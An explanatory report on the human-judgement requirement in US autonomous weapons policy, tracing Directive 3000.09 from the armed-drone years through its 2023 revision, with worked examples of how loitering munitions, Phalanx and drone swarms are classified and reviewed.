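# Human judgement in US autonomous weapons policy since the armed-drone era, compared with China and Russia

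## How a strike is decided and what the terms mean

In US military usage, an autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025) first issued a policy on such weapons in 2012. The current version is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Under the directive, designers must build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

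US policy allows the armed forces to develop and use lethal autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, corrects the common press error that the policy bans them. The Pentagon requires human judgement, and most of the argument since 2012 has been about how much judgement a strike needs and at what point. Campaigners and many states want a stricter standard, called "meaningful human control", while China and Russia describe their own limits in other terms.

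### From detection to damage assessment

Suppose a truck-mounted rocket launcher is shelling a US brigade, and the brigade wants to destroy it. The Department of Defense (2018), in the latest public edition of its joint targeting doctrine, divides the pursuit of a fleeting target into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. "Fix" includes identifying the target, and "target" covers both choosing what to hit and authorising the strike. The brigade therefore has to find the launcher, identify it, track it, select it, authorise the strike, fire, and assess the result.

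A surveillance drone picks up a warm, truck-sized shape at the edge of a wood. Staff may pursue it at once, hand it to the slower process for planned targets, keep watching, or drop it. If it proves to be an ambulance, they can enter it on the no-strike list. They turn more sensors on it until they are confident that it is the launcher and know its position precisely enough for a weapon to hit it. They also estimate how long it will stay within reach, and then track it. If it drives under trees and the sensors lose it, they have to identify it again, and may first have to find it.

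Selecting and authorising involve the most deliberation. Operations staff check the launcher against the commander's guidance, the law of war, the rules of engagement (orders on when forces may fire) and the lists of restricted sites. They estimate the harm to anyone nearby, compare the weapons available and recommend one. A military lawyer advises them and reviews the choice of target. The commander, or an officer with delegated authority, approves or refuses the strike. The crew then has to receive and understand the order to fire. Checks on the target's identity continue during the engagement in case something changes. Afterwards someone assesses the damage, and a confirmed miss may lead to a second attempt.

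The Department of Defense counts a weapon as semi-autonomous only if an operator decides which targets to engage. Software in such a weapon may acquire, track and identify potential targets, bring them to the operator's attention, rank the targets the operator has selected, time the shot, and steer the weapon in its final approach.

The distinction therefore depends on what counts as selecting a target, which the directive defines as identifying it "for engagement". Software that flags a truck as a possible launcher has not selected it unless it also marks the truck as the thing to hit and sets off the attack. The two cases could look identical on an operator's screen, but they differ in whether the weapon waits for her decision before attacking.

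Decision-support systems are targeting software that finds, ranks or recommends targets, while a separate weapon carries out the attack. The directive does not apply to systems that are not weapons, so a strike can pass through several automated steps before the weapon's class matters.

The pressure to hurry is not new either. The 2018 doctrine described aircraft that carry both sensors and weapons, whose crews could find and identify a target almost at once and then go through a much shorter approval process. The Pentagon revised the doctrine in April 2026 but did not publish the new edition. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report, the new edition contrasts current practice, in which "a human initiates actions", with future systems in which AI would initiate them while a human monitors.

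### In, on and out of the loop

The standard shorthand for that contrast is whether a human is *in*, *on* or *out of* the loop. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each engagement before it happens. With a human on the loop, the machine can proceed by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene after activation. The Pentagon's own categories are semi-autonomous, operator-supervised autonomous and autonomous weapon systems. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that these match the loop terms only roughly.

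A loitering munition is a small drone with a warhead that can circle over an area until it finds something to hit. Suppose one is sent after the rocket launcher. On its first flight, it streams video to an operator, and its software draws a box around anything that resembles a launcher. The operator decides which box holds the vehicle she wants and marks it, and the munition dives. Even if jamming cuts the link and the software steers the last few hundred metres alone, the weapon is still semi-autonomous, because the operator chose the target. It would also be semi-autonomous if she had chosen a specific target group, such as a particular battery of three launchers, but not if she had chosen "launchers of this model", because the directive doesn't count a general type of target as a specific group.

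For the second flight, the brigade changes the settings. The operator gives the munition a search area, a time limit and a target profile, meaning the shape and heat signature of that model of launcher. When the munition finds a match, it begins its dive without the operator's approval. The operator is watching and has a few seconds to call off the strike. This is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, with a human "on the loop".

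On the third flight, jamming cuts the link completely, so the munition is an autonomous weapon with the human out of the loop. The area, the profile and the software are unchanged. The munition attacks the first object that fits the profile, and nobody can recall it. The person who launched it knows what kind of object it will strike, but not which one, or exactly when or where.

The airframe was the same on every flight. In US usage, the second and third flights both count as autonomous, because an operator-supervised weapon is a kind of autonomous weapon rather than an intermediate class. This classification matters because certain autonomous weapons need approval from senior Pentagon officials before development and again before fielding, while weapons with only semi-autonomous modes do not.

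Real weapons show the same flexibility. The US arms maker Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an "operator on the loop", yet Just Security cites a 2023 interview in which the company's chief executive said that the operator makes the final call on each target. If so, Anduril's customers use the drone as a semi-autonomous weapon, though it could plausibly be an autonomous one. Both its design and its operating procedure would then keep it semi-autonomous, and the procedure is easier to change than the design.

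Human judgement in a strike is also hard for outsiders to observe. A 2021 UN report described the possible use of autonomous weapons in Libya's civil war, including the Turkish Kargu-2 drone, which engaged convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone had acted fully autonomously. Its manufacturer, STM, disputes that and says a human operator is meant to carry out its precision strikes.

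The loop terms fit worst with "fire and forget" missiles, which home in on a target after launch without further guidance from the crew. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2022) places them among semi-autonomous, "human in the loop" weapons, even though the crew may have no way to stop one in flight. The Pentagon reasons that crews follow tactics and procedures that make it likely that only the targets they selected will be in the seeker's view when it switches on. In this usage, a human "in the loop" has to choose the target before launch but need not keep control until impact.

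Just Security works through a harder case involving target groups, in which a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of tanks that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to seek cover. The directive does not make clear whether the drones may then hunt for single tanks that seem to have belonged to the formation. If they may, a weapon launched as semi-autonomous acts increasingly like the munition on its second or third flight, and the operator's original choice covers less and less of what the drones do.

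### Autonomy before modern AI

None of these functions requires machine learning. The US Navy has carried Phalanx, a radar-guided gun, on its ships since 1980 because a low-flying anti-ship missile may leave a crew only seconds to react. Once the crew puts it in automatic mode, the gun searches for, tracks and fires at anything its radar classes as a threat. Aegis, the radar and missile-control system on US cruisers and destroyers, also has an automatic mode and defends a much larger area.

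The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, counts close-in guns like these as autonomous weapons, or at least as weapons with autonomous modes. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) puts some loitering munitions in the same group, along with the active protection systems that militaries already use for defence. It also includes mines, as unsophisticated autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's directive excludes mines, so people who disagree about how common autonomous weapons are may be counting different things.

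The Israeli Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, is a drone that detects and destroys enemy radar emitters. It is closer to what people now worry about than a ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles, because it goes out and searches for its targets. Just Security judges that the Harpy was arguably an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's present definition, some two decades before the Pentagon first defined the term.

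Militaries have been able to use such weapons for decades partly because they have tightly restricted how they use them. According to the ICRC, forces typically use them only against objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, radars and warships, and mostly where there are no civilians or where barriers keep civilians out. Many of the weapons stay in one place, and an operator who can intervene supervises almost all of them in real time. Unlike an incoming missile, which is always a military object, a pickup truck is one only if somebody is using it to fight, and a sensor that matches shapes and heat signatures is poorly suited to detecting that. The ICRC is concerned that forces are loosening the limits on place and target while also starting to use AI in the earlier steps of targeting.

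### Whom the law binds

International humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in war, already applies to all these weapons. Three of its rules come up constantly in the debate. The rule of distinction allows attackers to direct force only at fighters, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives, according to the ICRC's casebook. The rule of proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated" (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2012, *Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)*). The rule of precautions requires attackers to do what is feasible to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. Civilian deaths in a strike on a lawful target are not automatically a violation, but an ICRC expert report treats them as lawful only if the attacker has complied with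 the rules of proportionality and precautions.

These duties fall on people, not weapons, because a commander can obey or break the law and a munition cannot. Both sides of the debate accept this. The Pentagon requires those who authorise, direct or operate autonomous weapons to comply with the law of war, and the ICRC holds that the humans who plan, decide on or carry out an attack must determine whether it is lawful and remain accountable for that judgement.

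In the ICRC's interpretation, a commander who launches the munition on its third flight has to assess in advance every strike it could make, anywhere in the search area and at any time while it is active, and has to allow for changes she could reasonably foresee. For example, a launcher that stands alone in a field at take-off may be parked beside a school twenty minutes later. The ICRC concludes that nobody can make such an assessment without strict limits on the weapon's targets, area and duration. It wants a treaty that imposes those limits and bans autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. The Pentagon's directive also limits a weapon to a timeframe and an area, but it sets no figures for them and requires only that they be consistent with the intentions of the commander and operator.

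Governments have discussed a possible treaty mainly through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 agreement whose separate protocols restrict or ban particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers. The CCW has 128 parties, according to the UN disarmament office's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* (2025). The parties decide by consensus, so any single state can block a proposal, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The United States, China and Russia therefore each hold a veto.

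## Human control in the armed-drone years, 2001 to 2012

In the decade before the Pentagon had a policy on autonomous weapons, the public argument about machines and killing was mostly about drones. Crews on the ground flew the armed drones of those years over a radio link, and people chose their targets, so the drones weren't autonomous. Drones still shaped the later policy, partly because they made people ask how much a distant operator knows about a target, and partly because running them took so much work that the Air Force became convinced it needed more automation.

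### How the fleet grew

The Predator began as an unarmed surveillance aircraft. The United States first fired missiles from one in combat in Afghanistan in October 2001, and the larger Reaper entered combat in 2007. The US Air Force's *United States Air Force Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009) lists the Predator as able to fly for 22 hours and carry 300 pounds externally, compared with 18 hours and 3,000 pounds for the Reaper. Crews used Predators mainly for surveillance and Reapers mainly for strikes, and the Air Force planned to fly only Reapers on these missions by 2016.

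The US Air Force measured the programme in combat air patrols. Each patrol is a standing commitment to keep an aircraft over an area around the clock, which takes several aircraft and crews. Between the start of the "war on terror" and May 2009, the number of Predator patrols rose by more than 520 per cent. The defence secretary had told the services to buy and field as many drones as they could, so the Air Force based its goal of 50 Predator and Reaper patrols by 2011 on how fast factories could make the critical components. The target then rose to 65. According to the Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap FY2011-2036* (2011), the 65 patrols needed 1,750 pilots, or about 27 for each.

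Flying hours grew just as steeply. By October 2006, coalition drones had flown almost 400,000 hours in the Afghan and Iraq campaigns, according to the Pentagon's *Unmanned Systems Roadmap 2007-2032*. They flew almost 500,000 hours in 2009 alone, though that count may include hand-launched aircraft, which the earlier one leaves out.

The House Intelligence Committee counted 167 unmanned aircraft in 2002 and more than 7,500 by 2012, about a third of all US military aircraft. The World (2017), reporting on a January 2012 paper for Congress, put the share at 31 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2005, but the article's own counts of 7,494 unmanned and 10,767 crewed aircraft give 41 per cent. These totals are easy to misread because few of the drones carried missiles. AIN's *New Report Reviews Pentagon’s UAS Plans* (2012) lists 161 Predators and 54 Reapers in the Air Force, under 3 per cent of the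 unmanned total. Most of the others were small surveillance aircraft that soldiers launch by hand.

### Who decided a strike

Operating drones took many people besides the pilots. The Air Force's staffing plan called for about 1,650 pilots, 1,440 sensor operators, 900 mission intelligence coordinators and 5,300 people to process and analyse what the aircraft collected. This last group would outnumber pilots by more than three to one. With maintenance staff and the operators of small drones, the force came to roughly 15,000 people.

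In a typical strike, a launch crew near the battlefield launched the aircraft and handed control by satellite to a second crew, often in the United States. The second crew's pilot flew the aircraft and released its weapons. The sensor operator steered the camera and held a laser on the target for the missile to follow. The mission intelligence coordinator gave them both information from other sources. Video analysts at other bases watched the same video and told the crew what they thought it showed.

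None of these people normally had the authority to order the strike. When troops on the ground needed help, their commander decided whether to strike, and a controller trained to direct air attacks cleared the crew to fire. When staff had chosen the target in advance, a more senior commander decided, with advice from a military lawyer. The pilot could question an order or decline to shoot. The crew also kept some control after launch, because the sensor operator could move the laser to steer the missile away if a child walked into view, as long as several seconds of flight remained.

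A pilot could fly the aircraft by hand, supervise it while it partly flew itself, or program its route beforehand, but the software had no part in choosing whom to attack. In its 2011 roadmap, the Department of Defense ranked unmanned systems by four levels of autonomy: human operated, human delegated, human supervised and fully autonomous. It wrote that all armed unmanned systems used lethal force only at the first level, where a human makes every decision. It placed the automatic defences of ships and bases at the third level. The 2012 directive excluded munitions that an operator guides by hand, such as a Predator's laser-guided missile.

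Critics of the drone programme often worried about how distance affected the people doing the killing. In 2010 Philip Alston, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, warned that people who fight through screens thousands of miles from the battlefield might develop a "Playstation" mentality to killing. Defenders answered that distance improved judgement. They argued that a Predator crew could watch a house for most of a day, while a fighter pilot passing overhead had minutes, and that a crew in no danger had no reason to shoot first. Both points seem fair to me as descriptions of the job, but neither establishes how much the crew could learn from the video.

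Drones produced far more video than staff could watch. The US Air Force admitted in 2009 that staff used most video live and that it then "falls on the floor" without full analysis. Two years later the Pentagon described its analysts as overwhelmed. The 2011 roadmap quotes General James Cartwright, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, complaining about an analyst who "stares at Death TV for hours on end" in the hope of spotting one valid target. Pentagon researchers wrote in a set of slides, *Autonomy PSC Roadmap* (2011), that the volume of data was pushing analysis "beyond human scale" and that shorter timelines were doing the same to decisions. They also wrote that operators trusted automation either too little or too much, a problem that more software would not fix.

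The proposed remedies were programs that would recognise targets, faces and voices and alert a person to them. Such a program leaves the human in the loop but influences which people and vehicles the human looks at.

### Signature strikes

A drone's camera showed what people were doing much better than it showed who they were. In a "personality strike", the attackers knew who they meant to kill. In a "signature strike", they fired at people they had not identified, whose behaviour over hours or days, or "pattern of life", matched signs that intelligence officers associated with militants. These signs included armed men driving towards the Afghan border or training at a remote camp.

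The CIA began signature strikes in Pakistan's tribal areas in 2008, under President George W. Bush, and continued them under Barack Obama. By November 2011 they made up most of the agency's drone strikes, according to the *Wall Street Journal*. In April 2012 the White House gave both the CIA and the military more freedom to attack unidentified people in Yemen, so the practice also extended to forces under the Pentagon's rules.

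The law of war allows soldiers to attack people whose names they don't know, and soldiers have always done so, going by uniform, position and conduct. In Pakistan and Yemen, fighters wore no uniform and many civilians carried guns, so identifying fighters depended on how well a given sign, or "signature", distinguished them from civilians. Kevin Jon Heller, a legal scholar who examined the reported signatures in 2013, judged some to be adequate grounds for attack, including handling explosives and transporting weapons for militants. He rejected others, including being a man of military age in an area of known terrorist activity.

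Every one of these strikes had humans in the loop, who watched the target, discussed it and approved the attack. But they were judging whether the scene fitted a pattern, and if the pattern was a poor guide to who was a fighter, watching more carefully would not have helped much. An analyst could still notice something the pattern left out, such as children in the convoy, whereas a munition searching for a shape and a heat signature could do so only if its designers had thought of it.

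The government's records were also poorly suited to identifying a bad signature. Jo Becker and Scott Shane reported in the *New York Times* in May 2012 that the administration counted all military-age men in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence proved them innocent after their deaths. Officials defended this as simple logic, arguing that people found with a senior al-Qaeda figure were probably up to no good. But under that rule, the government would usually record a strike on the wrong group of men as a success.

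### From "in the loop" to "on the loop"

Meanwhile, Pentagon planners were writing about drones that would depend less on people. Their 2005 roadmap graded autonomy on a ten-step scale, from remote guidance to fully autonomous swarms, and treated it mainly as a measure of engineering progress. In the April 2009 edition, they added an assurance that a human operator would, for a significant period, keep control of the decision to fire.

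The US Air Force went further six weeks later. It predicted that as computers sped up, people would "no longer be 'in the loop' but rather 'on the loop'", watching while machines carried out some decisions. By 2047, technology could cut the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting to microseconds or nanoseconds. Advances in AI would let aircraft make combat decisions within legal and policy limits "without necessarily requiring human input". The plan's final stage, for 2025 to 2047, was titled "Path Toward Full Autonomy" and included swarms and automatic target engagement.

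As a modest first step, the Air Force wanted one pilot to handle several aircraft on routine legs of a flight. It expected this to cut the number of operators needed for transit by up to 40 per cent. It was about 100 pilots short at the time.

It also worried about the radio link to its drones. Almost all of them depended on commercial satellites, and an enemy could jam the weak GPS signal they used to find their position. The planners therefore wanted to keep crewed aircraft as a hedge, in case the service was "lacking datalink assuredness or the political will to use autonomous strikes". In that passage, the planners already treat drones that attack by themselves as the alternative to drones with a dependable link, and the obstacle they name is political.

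Still, the plan did not authorise any such weapon. Letting a machine make lethal decisions was "contingent upon political and military leaders resolving legal and ethical questions", including when to allow it and who would be responsible for mistakes. The Air Force wanted those discussions soon, so that they would guide the technology's development. If leaders did permit some autonomy, commanders would set its level for each mission, much as they set rules of engagement. A human monitor could override the aircraft at any moment, but the plan did not explain how a person would usefully override decisions made in microseconds.

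Senior officers emphasised different things to different audiences. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Persistence-Plus Cockpit* reports that General William Fraser, at the public launch of the Air Force's drone plan in July 2009, assured listeners that "highly skilled airmen" were central to these systems. Colonel Eric Mathewson, who led the task force behind the plan, wrote in his slides, *AF UAS Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009), that drones were compelling "where the human is a limitation to mission success".

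In its statement of vision, the Department of Defense's 2011 roadmap foresaw "gradually reducing the degree of human control and decision making" that unmanned forces would require. Elsewhere it promised that for "the foreseeable future" decisions to use force, and the choice of individual targets, would be "retained under human control". The two statements are compatible if the first refers to flying, sensing and sorting data rather than killing. But the promise was only a forecast, with no date and no procedure for changing course. The roadmap did not specify whether the Pentagon would let developers build a drone that picked its own targets, or whom they should ask.

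### Why the Pentagon wrote a directive

The Department of Defense had itself identified this gap in the same roadmap, writing that policy guidelines would "especially be necessary" for autonomous systems that apply force. Its existing rules required personnel to follow the law of war when using any weapon, including unmanned ones, but did not specify which autonomous weapons a military service could develop or who had to approve them first.

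Safety was also a problem, because no amount of testing could guarantee that complex software would be free of errors. The roadmap warned that algorithms good at solving one problem "may fail, and fail badly" in a situation nobody had programmed them for. The military had already seen this kind of accident when Patriot air-defence batteries shot down friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

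A working group led by Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger then working on policy in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, drafted the new directive. It was meant to cover a future class of weapon as well as the older automatic ones, and to give the services a way to seek approval. Ashton Carter, the deputy defence secretary, signed the directive on 21 November 2012.

Four months earlier, a task force of the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon on technology, had finished a study of autonomy that the department commissioned in 2010. Its main criticism was that the military used autonomy too little. It attributed this partly to the wars, during which the military had rushed unmanned systems into the field before anyone had time to work out how to use them or train people properly. The task force also advised the Pentagon to stop ranking machines by level of autonomy, as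 the roadmap had done the year before. It argued that the division of work between people and software changes during a mission and looks different to a pilot than to a commander. It proposed that designers ask which decisions to give to the machine, at what stage, and with what burden on the people working with it. This advice concerned how to build effective systems and left the question of who may decide to kill to policymakers.

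A small group of academics founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009 to press for limits on military robots. On 19 November 2012, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity*, the first major report to call for a ban on fully autonomous weapons before any state fielded them. They argued that such weapons could not reliably tell civilians from fighters or weigh proportionality, and that nobody could fairly be held responsible when one killed unlawfully. They quoted the Pentagon's stated aim of gradually reducing human control as evidence of the direction of US policy. They also counted a weapon as fully autonomous if a human was nominally on the loop but had too little control to matter.

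Carter signed the directive two days later. It must have been in preparation before the campaigners published, and so was not a reply to them, because no defence department drafts and clears a policy in two days. Both documents responded to the same decade of drone use and the same published plans, but the campaigners concluded that states should prohibit the weapons, while the Pentagon set conditions for approving them.

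## What the US directive requires and how its defenders read it

The central clause of the 15-page directive that Carter signed in November 2012 required a weapon's design to allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. Kathleen Hicks, a later deputy secretary, replaced the directive with a 24-page version on 25 January 2023 but kept that clause. Most of the rest of the new version sets out how the Pentagon checks a weapon against the clause and who must approve the weapon.

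### The central clause and its scope

The clause is a rule about design, so a weapon complies if it gives commanders and operators the chance to use their judgement. A separate paragraph requires them to use the weapon "with appropriate care" and to follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement. The clause also applies to semi-autonomous weapons, including ordinary homing missiles. Because it names commanders as well as operators, the person whose judgement counts may be an officer who authorised the mission hours earlier and never saw the target. The Department of Defense defines neither "appropriate" nor "judgment" in its glossary.

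The directive applies throughout the department, from a weapon's design to its use in combat, and covers both lethal and non-lethal force. It does not bind the CIA, which is a separate agency. It excludes autonomous cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles, mines, unexploded ordnance, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator steers by hand. In 2023 the Pentagon also explicitly excluded anything that is not a weapon system. The directive therefore does not cover a program that chooses which enemy computers to disable, or an unarmed drone that finds targets for missiles launched by others.

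### Duties that apply to every covered weapon

Some requirements apply whether or not senior officials review the weapon. Testers must try it in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures, and look for unexpected behaviour. If the weapon can't complete an attack within the time and area the commander and operator intended, it must break off or get further input from the operator.

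These requirements are meant to prevent what the Pentagon calls an "unintended engagement", which means using force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, or causing unacceptable collateral damage. The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a paper for the CCW talks in Geneva, gives a less obvious example. Hitting an authorised target could also count as unintended if the two sides agree a ceasefire after a commander has authorised the strike but before the weapon arrives. The limit on time is meant to reduce this risk.

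In 2023 the Pentagon added that minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. It noted that the lowest possible risk would come from never engaging a target at all. The directive doesn't set the acceptable level, but it requires the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

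The directive also requires that a trained operator be able to understand the weapon's controls, tell her own actions from the machine's, check the system's status, and switch its functions on and off. The armed services must certify that operators are trained in what the weapon can do and how to use it, and must review that training periodically so that operators and commanders understand the weapon's limits. The US paper of 2018 ties these rules to studies of the Patriot batteries that shot down friendly aircraft. It concludes that operator error often causes such failures and that better training could prevent them.

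Lawyers must check each planned purchase or modification against domestic and international law, especially the law of war. Once a weapon is in service, its owners must watch for changes in its design or surroundings that call for new tests. Commanders may use it only in ways consistent with its testing, its operators' training and its approval, because a weapon that is safe at sea can be dangerous in a town.

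### How senior review works

Autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials unless they qualify for an exemption. Since 2023 the exemptions have covered:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend a staffed base or a crewed vehicle, ship or aircraft against attacks that leave little time to react or arrive in overwhelming numbers;
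- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels on operations;
- autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some forms of electronic attack.

The exemptions for autonomous weapons apply only when the targets are "materiel", the military's word for equipment. The directive doesn't prohibit autonomous weapons that select people as targets, but they always need senior approval.

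A programme office that claims an exemption is supposed to record its reasoning before formal development and again before fielding. Scharre, who led the 2012 drafting group, explains in his line-by-line commentary *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) that the old procurement process had no such "box to check", so a weapon could reach the troops without anyone asking whether it needed review. An office that is unsure can ask the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, which the Pentagon set up in 2023. The group advises and prepares the paperwork but doesn't make the decision. Its members come from the department's policy, procurement, research, legal, testing and AI offices and from the Joint Staff.

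If the weapon needs review, the request goes to the under secretary for policy. That official, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon before formal development. This stage begins at "Milestone B", the decision to start full engineering work, for the largest programmes, and after a preliminary design review for others. Laboratory research, prototypes and experiments come earlier and need no senior approval.

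The three officials verify that the weapon's design allows appropriate human judgement when it is used as the military plans, and that the design keeps attacks within the intended time and area. They check that the design and the plan for using the weapon together account for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also check for protection against failure and tampering, plans for realistic testing and for following the department's AI principles, and a preliminary legal review.

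Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research official, and the three officials review the weapon again. Plans are enough for the first review, but by the second, the weapon, its controls and its training must have been shown to let commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgement. Tests must have shown that engineers can reprogram the system fast enough to correct unwanted behaviour, and the lawyers must have finished their review. Approval then covers later versions of the weapon unless its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially, in which case the new version must go through both reviews again.

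The deputy secretary of defense may waive senior review "in cases of urgent military need". The directive does not define urgency or set an expiry date for waivers. Any of the officials who approve weapons can request one. A waiver removes only the senior review, so the central clause, the testing rules and the armed services' duty to conduct legal reviews still apply. But that review is how officials outside the programme check that the weapon leaves enough room for judgement. According to the Congressional Research Service, a law passed for the 2026 fiscal year requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver.

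There is little public evidence of how officials apply any of this. In 2019, at least six years after the directive was issued, a Pentagon spokesperson told the trade publication Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo senior review. By that account, senior officials had not had to decide what "appropriate" meant for any weapon. The publication reasoned that either no programme had met the conditions for review or any that did had received a waiver. In January 2023 officials told campaigners that they could not comment on specific weapons.

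### Three weapons put through the procedure

When a destroyer's crew puts the ship's Phalanx gun in automatic mode, the gun is autonomous, but a sailor watches it and can stop it. It fires only at objects and protects a crewed ship against attacks that the crew could not handle by hand. For these reasons, it needs testing and legal review but not senior approval, and the same was true in 2012. The exemption from senior approval would not apply if the Navy wanted the gun to pick out and shoot people on a pier.

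A drone for attacking tanks is semi-autonomous if an operator marks a particular formation on her screen and the drone strikes only vehicles in that formation, because she has selected a specific target group. It needs no senior approval as long as it has no autonomous mode. If its manufacturer has added a setting that lets it hunt for any tank it can find, then on Scharre's reading it must go to review. The Pentagon's flowchart is slightly looser, because its test is whether the weapon is "only intended to be used" as a semi-autonomous one. A programme office could answer yes for a drone whose hunting mode it planned to leave switched off.

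The 2012 directive also required that a semi-autonomous drone that lost its radio link must not select and attack targets that no authorised person had chosen. The 2023 version has no such rule. A drone designed to select and attack targets on its own after losing its link still needs senior approval, because it has an autonomous mode. But the directive no longer explicitly requires designers to prevent a semi-autonomous drone from doing this by accident, so they must rely on the general duty to minimise failures.

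Finally, a brigade asks for fifty small drones that will search a valley for two hours and attack any armoured vehicle they find. Armoured vehicles are a type of target, not a specific group, so the swarm is autonomous. It is attacking rather than defending, so no exemption applies and it needs both reviews. Using the checklist, officials would ask who sets the boundaries of the search, what that person must know about civilians in the valley, how the drones distinguish an armoured ambulance from a troop carrier, and what they do when the two hours run out. Test results would have to support the answers before the swarm could be fielded.

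If the officials are satisfied, the brigade may send the swarm out without anyone approving individual strikes. If the Army later wants the swarm to attack lorries, or to search a town instead of a valley, it would probably have to apply again. If a war starts before the reviews are complete, the deputy secretary can waive them. The directive therefore permits all three weapons, and only the swarm needs review outside the normal procurement process.

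### What changed in 2023

| Subject | 2012 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Person using the weapon | "Human operator" | "Operator", with a definition that specifies a person |
| Result of testing and training | Must "ensure" that the weapon works as anticipated | Must give "sufficient confidence" that it does |
| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints |
| Specific target group | No definition | A discrete group, such as a particular tank formation |
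| Exempt defensive weapons | Supervised weapons at staffed bases or aboard crewed platforms | Also networked weapons based elsewhere, and weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles |
| AI | No mention | Five ethical principles and an implementation strategy |
| Guidance on the review | Criteria only | Criteria, a working group and a flowchart |
| Request for a waiver | Names all the approving officials together | Any one of them may ask |
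| Legal review under a waiver | Expressly protected | No express protection in the waiver paragraph |

The 2023 directive replaced "human operator" with "operator". *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a critical analysis of the new text, argues that removing "human" changes the definition of an autonomous weapon, while Scharre holds that the core of the definition is the same. Scharre's reading is stronger, because the 2023 glossary defines an operator as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system", and the central clause still refers to human judgement. The Congressional Research Service's 2026 briefing still quotes "human operator" as if it were the current wording.

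The AI principles date from February 2020 and require the department's AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Traceable" means, among other things, that the relevant staff understand the technology and can audit its data and design. "Governable" includes the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The wording does not specify whether a person must be able to do this or whether the weapon may do it itself, which matters for a missile that operators cannot recall after launch.

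Changes to the exemptions have more practical effect. In 2012 a supervised defensive weapon was exempt from senior review only if it was at the base or aboard the platform it protected. Scharre points out that people nearby could then shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. Since 2023 the weapon can be elsewhere on a network and still be exempt. The military can also put one on an uncrewed ship or vehicle without senior approval. Scharre notes that this new exemption, unlike the one for crewed platforms, does not require the weapon to be for local defence against urgent or overwhelming attacks.

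In an interview with Breaking Defense, Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, gave an example of how far the exemption might stretch. A four-legged supply robot could have an autonomous cannon to defend itself, and if it wandered near enemy tanks, it could fight them without senior approval provided it did not target humans, though enemy tanks usually have people inside. The example is deliberately extreme, but the exemption's scope depends largely on the word "defending", which the directive doesn't define.

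The Pentagon presented the revision as a clarification. At the launch, Michael Horowitz, then director of its Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, called it "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense's *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role*. He attributed the timing to a rule that the department must reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years. The department's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* also cites changes in the department and in the world. Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department’s Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, likewise found more clarity than substantial change. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the new directive an inadequate response to the dangers of autonomous weapons, but agreed that it did not radically change the policy.

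"Clarification" is an accurate term for the definition of a target group, the flowchart and the working group. It fits the exemptions less well, because the Pentagon changed which weapons need senior approval. It also doesn't cover the new requirements, such as limits on area, fresh approval for heavily modified weapons, and a check on risks to non-targets. The revisions made the policy stricter in some ways and more permissive in others. The 2023 wording may not last long, because a presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the policy, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of the Bloomberg report on targeting doctrine.

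### No ban and no required loop

Horowitz has since become the directive's most explicit defender. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, an article for the national-security site War on the Rocks, Horowitz (2025) complains that people misread the 2012 policy in opposite directions. Campaigners seemed to think the Pentagon was stockpiling killer robots, while many people inside the Pentagon believed it had banned them. He thinks the second mistake still does harm because developers hold back from building weapons the policy allows.

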